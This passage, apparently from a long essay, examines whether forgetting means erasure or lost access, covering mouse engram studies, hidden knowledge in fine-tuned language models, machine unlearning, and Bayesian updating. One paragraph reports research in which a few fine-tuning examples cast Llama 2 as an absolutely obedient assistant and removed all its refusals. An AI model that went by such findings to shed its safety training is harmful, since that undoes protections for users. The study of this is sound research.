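McCloskey and Zaragoza found no difference between the two groups and argued that the false information had not affected memory at all. According to Loftus, some later studies also found no difference, but others found that misled people did worse even on this kind of test, including one of preschool children and one that used pictures of landscapes. So later information sometimes seems to damage memory, and not only change what people choose to report. The test cannot show whether the old memory has been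 altered or is only harder to reach.

### Switching a memory back on

Neuroscientists have since found a more direct way to look for missing memories. In *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia* (2015), Tomás Ryan and colleagues used genetically altered mice in which they could mark the brain cells active during a particular experience. The marked cells, in a part of the hippocampus, became sensitive to light. The mice received shocks in a box, and some then got a drug that stops cells from making the new proteins they normally need to form a lasting memory.

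The next day, untreated mice froze in fear when they returned to the box. The treated mice froze much less, so by the usual test they had amnesia. Ryan and colleagues then put them in a different box and shone light on the marked cells through an optical fibre. The treated mice froze about as much as untreated mice did under the same light.

The marked cells in the treated mice lacked the strengthened connections found in untreated mice, which many neuroscientists had thought were the memory itself. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the memory is stored in the pattern of connections between cells, and that stronger connections make it easier to retrieve. However, freezing shows only that the cells could still trigger fear, and is much weaker evidence of what the mice remembered about the box.

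Later studies applied the method to forgetting that drugs had not caused. Mice, like people, lose most memories from infancy, but Axel Guskjolen and colleagues (2018) used the same technique to restore an infant fear memory up to three months after it formed. In *Natural Forgetting Reversibly Modulates Engram Expression* (2024), James O'Leary and colleagues found that stimulating marked cells could restore a mouse's memory of an object it no longer seemed to recognize. They describe forgetting as a switch from an accessible state to an inaccessible one. That description fits the cases where light restored a memory, but these experiments can't establish that every forgotten memory still exists.

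### Can anyone show that a memory has gone?

A memory that comes back cannot have been erased. Showing that a memory has been erased is harder, because nobody can try every cue that might bring it back. The neuroscientist Michael Davis calls total erasure the "strong form of forgetting" and thinks it "probably can never be proven". A researcher would have to know every cellular and molecular change that formed the memory, and then show that each had been reversed. If any trace remained, someone might still design an experiment that retrieved the memory.

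Davis accepts that all the cells holding a memory can die, and gives the example of his mother, who by 90 could no longer say where her own mother was born. But he finds this case too obvious to be much use to science. He prefers the term "retrieval failure", which applies whether or not the memory has been erased. He isn't fully satisfied with that either, because a brain that kept everything would presumably have more trouble finding anything.

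This is a serious objection to any definition that requires a researcher to demonstrate erasure in a living brain, but it is less serious for the idea of erasure itself. Scientists accept many claims they cannot prove, and erasure becomes more likely if a wide range of cues fail and the person relearns no faster than a beginner. Erasure is also hard to prove in brains because we know too little about them. We know the whole state of the coin program, so we can prove that its two counts no longer contain the order of the tosses. Researchers can also copy a neural network's entire state, which gives them recovery tests that psychologists don't have.

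Another reply is to define forgetting relative to cues. David Rubin holds that we can only say someone has forgotten something given the cues available. This makes forgetting easy to test, but it also makes forgetting depend partly on things outside the learner. Rubin accepts that when a building is demolished, people forget things that a visit would have brought back. Sanati and colleagues could not accept this, because they require forgetting to be a property of the learner, and demolishing the building changed nobody's memory.

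John Wixted avoids this by keeping the cue the same. A person forgets an item if the probability of retrieving it from long-term memory with cue q is lower at a later time t2 than it was at t1:

p(R, t1 | q) > p(R, t2 | q).

In Wixted's example, someone eats at a restaurant called Maria's Cocina on Sunday. On Monday the word "Maria" brings "Cocina" to mind, but a month later it doesn't. Wixted counts this as forgetting, whatever has happened to the trace in the brain. He would not count it if the person had never taken in the name, or if the tester had used a weaker cue the second time. He also excludes changes in how readily people say "yes, I've seen that", since these can raise or lower a recognition score while memory stays the same.

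Testing with a single cue can miss a loss, as the prediction for the next toss did when the coin program's counts were halved. We can extend the test by specifying a set of cues and asking what the learner can retrieve with any of them. By this standard, Ryan's treated mice had forgotten the shock relative to the sights and smells of the box, but not relative to a set that includes light on the marked cells. Both claims can be tested without proving that no trace remains. The choice of cues depends on the purpose. For example, a set used to predict how a mouse will behave in the wild can leave out light on the marked cells.

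Keeping the cues constant does not separate forgetting from a change of belief, though. Wixted's definition deliberately leaves open why retrieval fails, and he would extend it to other kinds of memory as long as the conditions stay the same. If we apply it to conditioned fear and take freezing as the sign of retrieval, a rat that stops freezing at the same tone in the same box counts as having forgotten, even if it has only learned that the shocks are over.

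## When a neural network's score falls, is the knowledge gone?

A researcher who suspects that a neural network still holds an answer it no longer gives can experiment on copies of the network and leave the original unchanged. The researcher can give one copy a different prompt, retrain another a little, and read the internal activity of a third. Such tests have found a good deal of hidden knowledge in networks that seemed to have forgotten it, though some of the tests could have added part of that knowledge.

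### Asking in a different way

The easiest test is to change the prompt. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan found that abilities that models seemed to lose in fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, came back when the prompt looked less like the fine-tuning data. They suggested that a language model first infers which task it is facing, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new tasks, so the old abilities remain but go unused.

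Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in larger models and ordinary language tasks. In one example, a model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was "entailment". After training on other tasks, including one with topic labels, the model answered "Health and Wellness", which names a topic instead of judging how the two sentences are related.

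In their first test, Sun and colleagues gave models the opening words of a correct explanation and let them finish it. One 13-billion-parameter model regained its old score on one task after seeing 30 percent of the explanation, and on another after seeing 40 percent. But according to the researchers' own check, only the first 20 percent was free of hints about the answer, and seeing that much only partly restored the scores.

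For each task, they then picked 100 questions that the model had once answered correctly and now got wrong, and had a program search for a meaningless string of characters to add to each one. With the strings added, the model answered over 90 percent of the questions correctly. Because the strings are meaningless, they cannot explain the task. But the program chose each string because it made the model produce a target text, which in one version was the correct answer itself. The tasks also had only a few possible answers, so a search this powerful might get "entailment" out of a model that had never learned to compare sentences. Useful checks would be to run the search on such a model and to see whether it could produce wrong answers just as easily.

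### Retraining on some of the old questions

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested for hidden knowledge by retraining. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a city of work. They trained a language model from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people. Next, they trained it to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people.

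Within the first 150 of the 62,500 planned training steps on the new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. It later rose slowly to about 20 percent.

To find out how much knowledge was left, Zheng and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout training. They trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps still scored nearly 100 percent, and those from the end scored 96 percent. So the model had permanently lost at most about 4 percent of the answers, while its ordinary score had dropped by about 80 points. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, a fall in performance that leaves the knowledge stored and recoverable.

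Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop in score to a loss of task alignment, meaning the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They write performance as the sum of task alignment and underlying knowledge. A product would fit better, because a sum, taken literally, would give half marks to a model that knows everything but can't answer any questions. Their evidence comes from the model's weights. When the model first learned to answer questions about people it had already read about, it gained a way of answering but no new facts. The first 150 steps of training on new people changed the weights along nearly the same directions as that earlier training, and Zheng and colleagues infer that these steps were undoing it. The layers nearest the input mattered most. Keeping them fixed raised the final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 percent without any old data,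 while mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77 percent.

The questions about the new people had the same form as the old questions, so it is not obvious why learning to answer the new ones should undo the ability to answer the old ones.

### What a recovery test has to rule out

Retraining is a fair test only if it does not supply the missing facts. Testing on questions not used in retraining is necessary but may not be enough. In the biographies that Zheng and colleagues used, everyone with the same employer works in the same city, so a model that relearned a person's employer could work out the city without remembering it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) also required that nobody should be able to guess the tested facts from the facts used in retraining.

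A test also needs a comparison with a model that never learned the facts. Suppose retraining raises a model's score on facts it once learned from 10 percent to 60, and the same retraining raises the score of a model that never saw them from 0 to 45. Only the 15-point difference between the final scores is then good evidence of memory. Ebbinghaus compared relearning a poem with learning a new one for much the same reason.

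The main experiment of Zheng and colleagues meets this standard well. Knowing half of the invented birthdays doesn't help a model predict the other half, so a model without the facts should score close to zero. They also ran the test on copies of the model saved while it was first being trained on the biographies and was still learning who these people were.

Another of their experiments is less convincing. The chat model Llama 2 refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. Training on ten examples of refusing then brought its refusal rate back to about 99 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the original safety training had survived. But they didn't test whether a model without any safety training could learn to refuse from the same ten examples. If it could, the result may only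 show that refusing is easy to learn.

Prompts can supply information too. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that both retraining tests and prompt tests added new information to the models being tested, and it recommends that tests add as little as possible.

### Old facts that return without help

The concern about added information disappears if the old facts come back while the network trains on something else. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case, again with invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. The researchers randomly split each attribute's possible answers, which numbered between 127 and 221, into two halves. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned 2,000 people with answers from the first half (group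 A) and 2,000 with answers from the second (group B). It then trained on 500 new people and none of the old ones.

When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly together. When they came only from the second half, recall of B held up well at first, but recall of A fell sharply, recovered and then declined again. In a transformer of the usual design, recall of A fell to 53 percent by step 30, rose to 93 percent and later fell to 75 percent. In a simpler design, it fell to 12 percent and was at 29 percent after 1,200 steps. Guessing can't explain the recovery, because each half contained at least 60 possible answers.

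A fact can disappear from a network's answers and return, as an example with made-up scores shows. Suppose the network scores towns as possible homes for Anna, and the towns are split into two halves. In the first half, Boston gets 5 and Chicago 3. In the second, Denver gets 1 and Miami 0. The network correctly answers "Boston", the town with the highest score. Training on people from second-half towns then adds 6 to every town in that half, whoever the question is about. Denver now has 7, so the network gets Anna wrong. But Boston is still ahead of Chicago, and subtracting the 6 would restore the right answer.

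Palit and colleagues found this pattern in the simpler transformer. At the lowest point, it recalled only 12 percent of the facts about A, but for 86 percent of them the right answer still ranked first within its own half.

### Why the shift comes and goes

To explain why training on strangers changes the scores for Anna, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller network that behaves in the same way. It stores each fact as a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key of fact i is

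k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i.

Here μ is the part that all the keys share, e_i is a random part specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys share. Questions about home towns have a lot in common because only the name changes.

The network multiplies the key by a table of weights to get an internal representation, h. Correcting a mistake about one fact changes the weights, and this moves the representation of every key that resembles the corrected one. Any two keys overlap by about α, so the representation of an old fact a changes at the rate

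dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact it is, so all the old representations move together. How far they move depends on whether the new errors agree. If all the new answers lie in the second half, every correction pushes that way, but if they lie in both halves, the pushes largely cancel. This is why the collapse needs both shared keys and concentrated answers.

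The recovery depends on normalization, a step in which a transformer rescales each representation to a fixed length. Suppose that length is 1, and the part of a representation that is specific to one fact has length 3. With no shared shift, rescaling reduces that part to 1. Adding a shared shift of length 4 at right angles to it makes the total length 5, so rescaling leaves the shift at 0.8 and the fact-specific part at 0.6 instead of 1.

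Early in training, shrinking the specific parts helps the network with the new people because it weakens the wrong answers the network still has for them. Once the network has learned the right answers, the same shrinking weakens those too, so further training reduces the shift. The same shift affects the old facts, so they come back as well, although no training example mentions them.

Palit and colleagues express this in an equation for the size of the shift, s:

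ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

Here σ is the length of the specific parts, and d is the number of dimensions. The two γ terms measure how strongly the shared direction (γ_sh) and the specific parts (γ_ind) favour the right answers for the new facts over the network's current predictions. The shared direction can select the correct half but not the correct answer within it, so γ_sh soon falls to nearly zero. After that, the shift grows while γ_ind is negative, meaning that the specific parts point to wrong answers, and shrinks once γ_ind turns positive. A fuller version of the equation, using values measured during training, reproduced the actual shift to within 1 percent of its range. Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh, which does not include γ_ind. When Palit and colleagues removed normalization from the small network, performance on the old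 facts collapsed and never recovered.

Erosion, by contrast, happens because each old representation also drifts a little towards the answers of new facts whose keys resemble its own. These drifts differ from fact to fact, and nothing in the training reverses them. When the small network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer of a random new fact.

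### Taking the shift away

If the shared shift only hides the old facts, removing it should bring them back. Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in scores across all the group A facts about one attribute, then subtracted it from each fact's scores. Because the correction is the same for everyone, it can't add information about who comes from Boston. In the usual transformer, it raised recall from 53 percent to 99 percent at the lowest point of the collapse, and left only the slow decline.

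Hiding and erosion are not completely separate, though. When Palit and colleagues kept only the average change, the collapse was smaller than the real one. The shift brings many old facts close to losing, and the drift then makes some of them lose.

In the small network, they could also remove the shared part from the weights themselves. When recall was at its lowest, this raised it from 17 percent to 100 percent. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55 percent to 91 percent, and could not recover the remaining 9 percent because of erosion.

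Real language models do not learn their facts in two separate halves, so Palit and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, a public model with about a billion parameters. The model recalled 87 percent of 422 facts at the start. They tracked its recall of these facts while training it on either invented people or the companies that make certain real products. They then removed the strongest direction from the total change in each weight matrix, which should carry most of the shared shift. The table gives recall in percent.

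| New facts | Training steps | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. With the invented people, the old facts partly recovered during training and then eroded, as in the transformer trained from scratch. With the products, they never recovered. Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to the information in product names. A car's name gives a clue to its maker, so the shared direction keeps helping with the new facts and training doesn't remove it. The invented people's names give no clues about them. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of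 facts also differ in other ways and the result comes from only one model.

The edit also removed part of what the model had just learned, so it might only have rewound the training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared each edited model with an unedited version from the point in training when that version knew the same share of the new facts. For the products, when both knew 66 percent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 79 percent of the old facts and the unedited one 72 percent. The edit therefore does more than rewind the training, but its advantage for the products is 7 percentage points, not the 24 implied by the last row of the table.

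Palit and colleagues also offer an answer to the puzzle in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. They suggest that a shift towards the new answers may be one form of lost task alignment. Such a shift could hide the old answers even when the questions have the same form.

### Traces inside the network

A model can also carry signs of a fact that it never mentions. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a four-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one after another. One was about a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the final model answered only 1 percent of the questions about earlier facts.

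In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact but still gave the statement of that fact a higher probability than it had before learning it. In half of these cases, the model kept at least 69 percent of the original gain in log probability. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained something from a fact taught later.

O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the facts are recoverable. The baseline is also a problem, because a model taught twenty strange statements in the same style might assign a higher probability to any strange statement, including one it had never seen. One could test for this by teaching a model nineteen of the facts and measuring the probability it assigns to the twentieth.

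Their other main result is that the loss depended on how they taught the ten facts that followed the old one. When they taught those facts as repeated statements, the model later answered 8 or 9 percent of the questions about the old fact. When they used 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 44 to 48 percent. Repetition also changed the weights more, which may account for some of the difference. Teaching the old fact itself with varied examples had no clear effect on how well it survived.

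In image networks, researchers can look for traces with a probe, a simple program that tries to read information from a network's internal activity. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, asked whether a linear correction is enough to restore what a network seems to have lost. They showed the network pictures from an old task before and after it learned new ones. They then fitted a formula that converts the new representation, h, back into the old one:

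T(h) = Wh + b.

W is a table of numbers and b is a fixed shift, both chosen to fit the old task's training pictures. The researchers tested the formula on other pictures. To see what it recovered, they used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into recurring patterns such as "furry animal" or "red object". They treated these patterns as stand-ins for concepts.

Filus and colleagues classify some of the concepts that were active before the new training as still active afterwards, and others as "seemingly deleted". They call a seemingly deleted concept recovered if the linear formula reactivates it, decodable if the formula doesn't but a probe can still partly predict where the concept used to appear, and lost otherwise.

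The correction brought back many of the seemingly deleted concepts and most of the accuracy on the old task. Recovery was best with Learning without Forgetting, which trains a network to keep giving the answers that its earlier copy gave. Recovery was incomplete with the other three methods, and with two of them it got worse as the network learned more tasks. A simple nonlinear correction did no better. Filus and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that some information was partly lost.

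They found no concept that was completely lost, but their standard for "lost" is almost impossible to meet. A concept counts as lost only if a probe never detects it correctly, and even a probe that guessed at random would usually detect it at least once. The recoveries also need to be compared with those from a network that had never trained on the old task. The formula had many of that task's pictures to learn from, so it might restore some of these patterns even from that network's activity.

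Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, give a geometric account of when a correction of this kind must fail. They treat each feature that a layer represents, such as "yellow", as an arrow φ_i with a direction and a length. A feature's share of the available space is

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²,

where the sum runs over all the features in the layer. If "yellow" is at right angles to every other feature, its share is 1. Further training might rotate it, so that later layers look for it in the wrong place, but realigning those layers would restore it. If training instead rotates "yellow" until it points exactly the same way as "curved", with the same length, each has a share of 1/2. Later layers can then no longer tell a yellow object from a curved one, and no realignment will help. The same is true if the arrow shrinks to nothing.

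### When the network is full

The competition between features for space suggests that limited capacity is a more general cause of real loss. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with six million parameters could hold about 2.7 megabytes, roughly as much as a few long novels in plain text.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models of this size mainly on English and then taught them Spanish. One had seen 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the other had seen 17,000 per parameter, or about 100 billion in all. During the Spanish training, Marek and colleagues penalized any change in the models' predictions on text the models had generated before that training. With this penalty, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish without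 getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. When the penalty was strong, the small and heavily trained models never reached the target level of Spanish.

This looks more like overwriting than loss of access, because the penalty worked against every change in the old predictions and so should have corrected a shift that only made the English inaccessible. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same level in their first training.

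However, Marek and colleagues used model size and prediction error as proxies for how full a model was, rather than measuring the stored information directly. They cite other work in which models with longer initial training became harder to fine-tune, so a lack of space may not be the whole explanation. Most of their models were tiny, with at most 46 million parameters. The problem could still affect much larger models, because some developers use up to 60,000 training tokens per parameter for models that are cheap to run.

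If a network's storage is full and it learns something new, it must lose something old, unless it finds a more compact way to store the information. This argument from capacity doesn't depend on finding the right prompt or probe. But we can't use it to tell which facts are gone, and it doesn't apply to a model with spare capacity, such as the lightly trained one.

### Removing knowledge on purpose

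Machine unlearning researchers try to make networks lose particular information, such as private data. They also have to check whether information is gone when a network stops giving it. Deeb and Roger tested unlearning methods on facts that models had learned in their original training, and could still recover 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. In most cases, the methods had made the facts harder to reach without removing them.

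*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that after unlearning, a model can pass tests of its output while recoverable traces of the data it was meant to forget remain in its internal representations. It recommends comparing the model with one retrained from scratch without that data. The two will never match exactly, because training involves chance, but differences that are structured rather than random suggest that the data still influence the model.

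This comparison partly answers Michael Davis's doubt that anyone could prove a memory had been erased from a brain. A neuroscientist has no copy of the animal that lived the same life without the experience, but an engineer can make such a copy of a network by training the whole model again. This is expensive, and rarely practical for the largest models.

A network can also forget a fact without matching the retrained model. For example, it might lose the name of the town where Anna was born but still favour American towns in answers about her. It would then differ from a network that had never read about Anna, although neither could name the town.

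## How can a learner change its beliefs without forgetting?

To tell forgetting from a justified update, a tester needs a standard for how a learner with given beliefs should respond to given evidence. Philosophers usually take this standard from Bayesian probability, which describes beliefs as credences, or degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. The usual rules for credences fit a learner that never loses evidence, and philosophers disagree about what should replace them for a learner that does.

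### Updating on new evidence

Suppose Ruth is 80 percent sure that her neighbour Tom is away, because she saw him put a suitcase in his car. Tom always has a light on in the evening when he is at home, and a timer turns it on one evening in four when he is away. Ruth looks out that evening and sees that the light is on.

Before she looked, Ruth should have given a 20 percent chance to Tom being away with the light on (a quarter of 80), and also 20 percent to his being at home with the light on. The light rules out everything else, so her credence that he is away should now be 50 percent. Philosophers call this rule conditionalization. In the notation that Briggs uses in *Distorted Reflection* (2009), a learner with credences Cr who learns E, and nothing stronger, should move to

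Cr_E(A) = Cr(A | E) = Cr(A and E)/Cr(E).

For Ruth, this is 0.2/0.4, or 50 percent. Her credence has dropped by 30 points, but the suitcase still affects it. Without the suitcase, she might have thought Tom as likely to be at home as away, and the light would then have lowered her credence to 20 percent.

Briggs gives the standard argument for the rule, which is that anyone who plans to update differently will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose Ruth plans to ignore the light and stay at 80 percent. Before looking, she sells a bookmaker a ticket that pays $100 if Tom is away, and they agree to cancel the sale if the light is off. She charges $50, which is fair by her credences. If the light is on, she buys the ticket back for $80, which now seems fair to her, and loses $30. A side bet on the light, also fair by her credences, pays her $18 if it is on and costs her $12 if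 it is off, so she ends up $12 poorer either way. The argument assumes that she cannot be mistaken about whether the light is on.

The bets exploit Ruth's plan, and nobody could have designed them from her two credences alone. Skyrms (1993) points out in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments* that coherence in this sense belongs to a whole strategy for updating, not just to a pair of credences from different days. The two credences alone also don't show whether Ruth forgot something, because she could have gone from 80 percent to 50 if she had forgotten the suitcase and never looked out of the window.

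Conditionalization can lower any credence except a certainty. If Cr(A) is 1, then Cr(A | E) is also 1 for any E that the learner thought possible. A learner that conditionalizes on E becomes certain of E, so it must stay certain of all the evidence it has received. A learner that forgets some of its evidence therefore violates conditionalization, even if it behaves sensibly afterwards.

### Expecting to change one's mind

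Ruth can also work out in advance how her credence might change. If the light is on, which she thinks is 40 percent likely, her credence that Tom is away would fall to 50 percent. If it is off, which she thinks is 60 percent likely, she would be certain that he is away. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8, her present credence.

This is an instance of the Reflection principle, which van Fraassen defends in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995) and first proposed in 1984. If P is a learner's present credence and p_t its credence at some later time t, then

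P(A | p_t(A) = x) = x.

That is, supposing that I will later have credence x in A, my credence in A should now be x. It follows that my present credence should equal the one I expect to have, averaged over the possibilities:

P(A) = Σ x × P(p_t(A) = x).

Van Fraassen gives the example of a weather forecaster who says at 6 p.m. that the chance of rain is 50 percent and updates the forecast at 8 a.m. If the forecaster's own procedures will lower that figure to below 20 percent whatever data come in overnight, something is wrong with the evening forecast. He also states a more general principle for people with vague opinions, which requires only that a person's present opinion lie within the range of opinions they might later hold. Any learner who conditionalizes satisfies it. But van Fraassen doesn't think rational people must always conditionalize, and he offers Reflection as a weaker condition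 they should still meet.

Reflection allows a learner to change its mind often and by a lot, as long as it doesn't expect the changes to go in one direction on average. Sanati and colleagues set a similar condition, called self-consistency, for simulated updates: training on data drawn from the learner's own predictions should leave those predictions unchanged on average.

The formula for the average is weaker than the principle it comes from, at least when we apply it to one belief at a time. Suppose a coin has landed out of sight, and a man is about to take a pill that will make him certain of either heads or tails, at random. His expected later credence in heads is 1/2, which equals his present credence, so the formula holds. But learning that he will soon be certain of heads would give him no reason to believe now that the coin landed heads, so the principle fails.

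### A forgotten dinner and a drug

William Talbott published the best-known example involving memory loss in 1991. In Briggs's retelling, someone is eating spaghetti for dinner. They expect to forget this meal but remember that they have spaghetti on 10 percent of evenings. So they are sure that their later credence in having had spaghetti tonight will be 0.10. Reflection requires them to adopt that credence now, even though they can see that they are eating spaghetti.

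Reflection fails here because the diner's later credence will no longer take into account the sight of the spaghetti. When a learner conditionalizes, each possible later credence is based on everything it knows now plus something more, so the later credences average out to the present one.

In this case the averaging works in the other direction. The forgetful diner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they were once certain of having spaghetti that evening, and a 90 percent chance that they were certain of not having it. The average of those earlier credences is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.10. Spohn (2023) makes this a general rule. If a learner is sure that it has changed for the worse, its present credence should be the average of the credences it might have had before:

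P_1(A) = Σ π_0(A) × P_1(π_0).

Here P_1 is the present credence, and π_0 stands for each state of belief the learner may have been in earlier.

Van Fraassen suggests in reply to Talbott that, a year after such a meal, a person should have a definite opinion about how often they used to eat that food, but no opinion about whether they ate it on that particular day. An opinion vague enough to cover every probability from 0 to 1 cannot conflict with the earlier certainty. This preserves Reflection but ignores relevant evidence. Someone who knows only that they ate spaghetti one evening in ten has good reason to bet, at anything close to even odds, that they didn't eat it on the evening in question. The reply also doesn't help with a learner that always gives a definite probability, as most neural networks do.

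David Christensen's cases involve no loss of memory. In one, a drug makes people 99 percent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who followed Reflection and expected to take the drug would already have to be 99 percent sure that they can fly this way. Van Fraassen argues that a person in the grip of such a drug no longer has opinions in the full sense, so Reflection doesn't apply to them. That may be right about the drug, but it would be strange to say the same of somebody who has forgotten a dinner.

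Briggs instead restricts the principle to learners that are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. Learners that are nearly certain should come close to following Reflection. The diner and the drug-taker are both exempt, because neither expects to conditionalize. Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) also rejects Reflection as a general requirement, but argues that it can be irrational to deliberately bring about a change that violates it. On that view we could criticize someone who chooses to take the drug, but not someone who simply expects to forget.

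These exceptions count against defining forgetting as any departure from Reflection. The drug adds a belief without removing a memory. In another of Briggs's examples, an agnostic is considering a university where the professors hold that people may choose what to believe, and is 90 percent sure of becoming a believer there. The agnostic could become a believer without forgetting anything, by applying different standards to the same evidence.

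### Two roads to Shangri-La

Frank Arntzenius (2003) described a stranger case. Monks toss a fair coin to decide which of two roads a traveller will take to Shangri-La. If it lands heads, the traveller goes through the mountains, and if tails, by the sea. The monks will replace a sea traveller's memories of the journey with memories of the mountains, but they won't alter a mountain traveller's memories. The traveller knows all this from the start. The coin lands heads, so the traveller goes through the mountains.

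A traveller on the mountain road can see the mountains and is certain of the route. On arrival, the traveller still remembers them perfectly well, but would have had the same memories after taking the road by the sea. The memories are therefore not evidence for either road, so the traveller's credence in having come through the mountains should be 1/2.

It is hard to call this forgetting. By Wixted's definition the traveller has forgotten nothing, because no memory has faded and any cue that would have brought back the mountains an hour before the traveller arrived will still do so an hour afterwards.

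Information is still lost in one sense. On the road, someone who could read the traveller's state could tell whether the route was by mountain or by sea. If the monks do their work perfectly, travellers by either route are in the same state on arrival, so that state no longer carries information about the route, even though the monks never touched the mountain traveller's memory. But this loss depends entirely on what the monks would have done if the coin had landed tails, which fits badly with the demand that forgetting be a property of the learner.

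The drop isn't a justified update in the usual sense either. The traveller knew the monks' plan all along and learns nothing on arrival that suggests they came by sea. Conditionalization also can't produce the drop, because it never lowers a certainty. The LessWrong post *Person moments make sense of anthropics* argues that conditionalizing on evidence is enough in cases like this one. But to get from certainty to 1/2 by conditionalizing, the traveller would have to start again from credences that leave out what they saw on the road, and so stop counting that evidence.

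The traveller has lost evidence without losing a memory, and a credence of 1/2 is a reasonable response to that loss, so the drop seems to be neither forgetting nor an ordinary justified update. However, Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant of the Shangri-La case to argue that a person's evidence doesn't depend only on how they are now and can still include facts about the past. One could then hold that the mountain traveller still has the journey as evidence and should stay certain. The difficulty is that a sea traveller with exactly the same memories would be just as confident and would be wrong.

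### What to believe after losing evidence

Michael Titelbaum changes the updating rule so that certainties can lapse. Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, presents a rule called Generalized Conditionalization, which compares any two times. If P_0 is the earlier credence and P_1 the later, it requires that

P_1(A | what the learner lost) = P_0(A | what the learner gained).

In other words, the earlier and later selves should agree once we give the later self what it has lost and the earlier self what it has yet to learn. If the learner has lost nothing, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

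The day before the dinner, Talbott's diner had a credence of 10 percent in spaghetti. Once they have forgotten the meal, they have no certainties about that evening beyond those they had the day before, so their credence should return to 10 percent. By the same reasoning, the traveller to Shangri-La should return to the credence of 1/2 they had before the coin toss. Their new memories don't change this, because they would have had them whichever way the coin landed. Bradley (2021) also holds that people should return to their earlier priors after memory loss, and treats doubts about one's own reasoning in a similar way.

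In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson reaches similar results by identifying a person's evidence with everything they know. The evidential probability of A is P(A | K), where K is that knowledge and P measures how plausible things are before any investigation. When K shrinks, something that had probability 1 can become uncertain. In the Shangri-La case, the answer depends on whether the traveller still knows on arrival which road they took, which is what people disagree about. K can also shrink without forgetting, as it does when the quiz contestant believes a friend who says Sydney.

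Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss go further and hold that the rules of rationality apply only to one moment at a time. On this view, what a person ought to believe depends on their present evidence, and their own past opinions matter only as a stranger's might. The forgetful diner who says 10 percent is therefore entirely rational, because no rule connects that answer with the earlier certainty.

Spohn objects that Hedden's version needs the strong assumption that any body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief. Without that assumption, we would still need rules for getting from one state to the next. Spohn knows of only one positive attempt to say what that state would be, and thinks centuries of scepticism count against its success. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising attempts to replace rules across time with rules for a single moment have failed,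 though it sketches a new one. Briggs adds that a person who couldn't rely on their earlier conclusions would find it hard to reason or plan.

This dispute matters less for measuring forgetting than for deciding whether to blame someone for it. Spohn calls forgetting "arational", meaning that, like getting tired, it falls outside the rules for changing one's mind rather than violating them. Even if Hedden and Moss are right, the diner once knew about the spaghetti and now doesn't, and a measure of forgetting should record that. Their view mainly implies that a learner can forget a lot and still believe exactly what its remaining evidence supports.

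Real learners usually gain and lose evidence at the same time. Suppose the diner forgets the meal and then finds an empty tomato tin in the bin, which is twice as likely to be there if they had spaghetti. The odds that they had spaghetti go from 1:9 to 2:9, so their credence should rise from 10 percent to about 18. Spohn points out that neither of his rules covers such cases. The diner at the table shouldn't defer to this later opinion, because it will leave out the meal, and the later diner shouldn't go back to what they used to think, because they now have the tin. One would have to ask what the diner would believe if they had found the tin without forgetting the meal, and Spohn leaves open how to answer this in general.

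### Giving up a belief and losing a concept

Logicians often ignore degrees of confidence and study which statements a learner accepts. They can then ask exactly what the learner loses when it stops accepting one.

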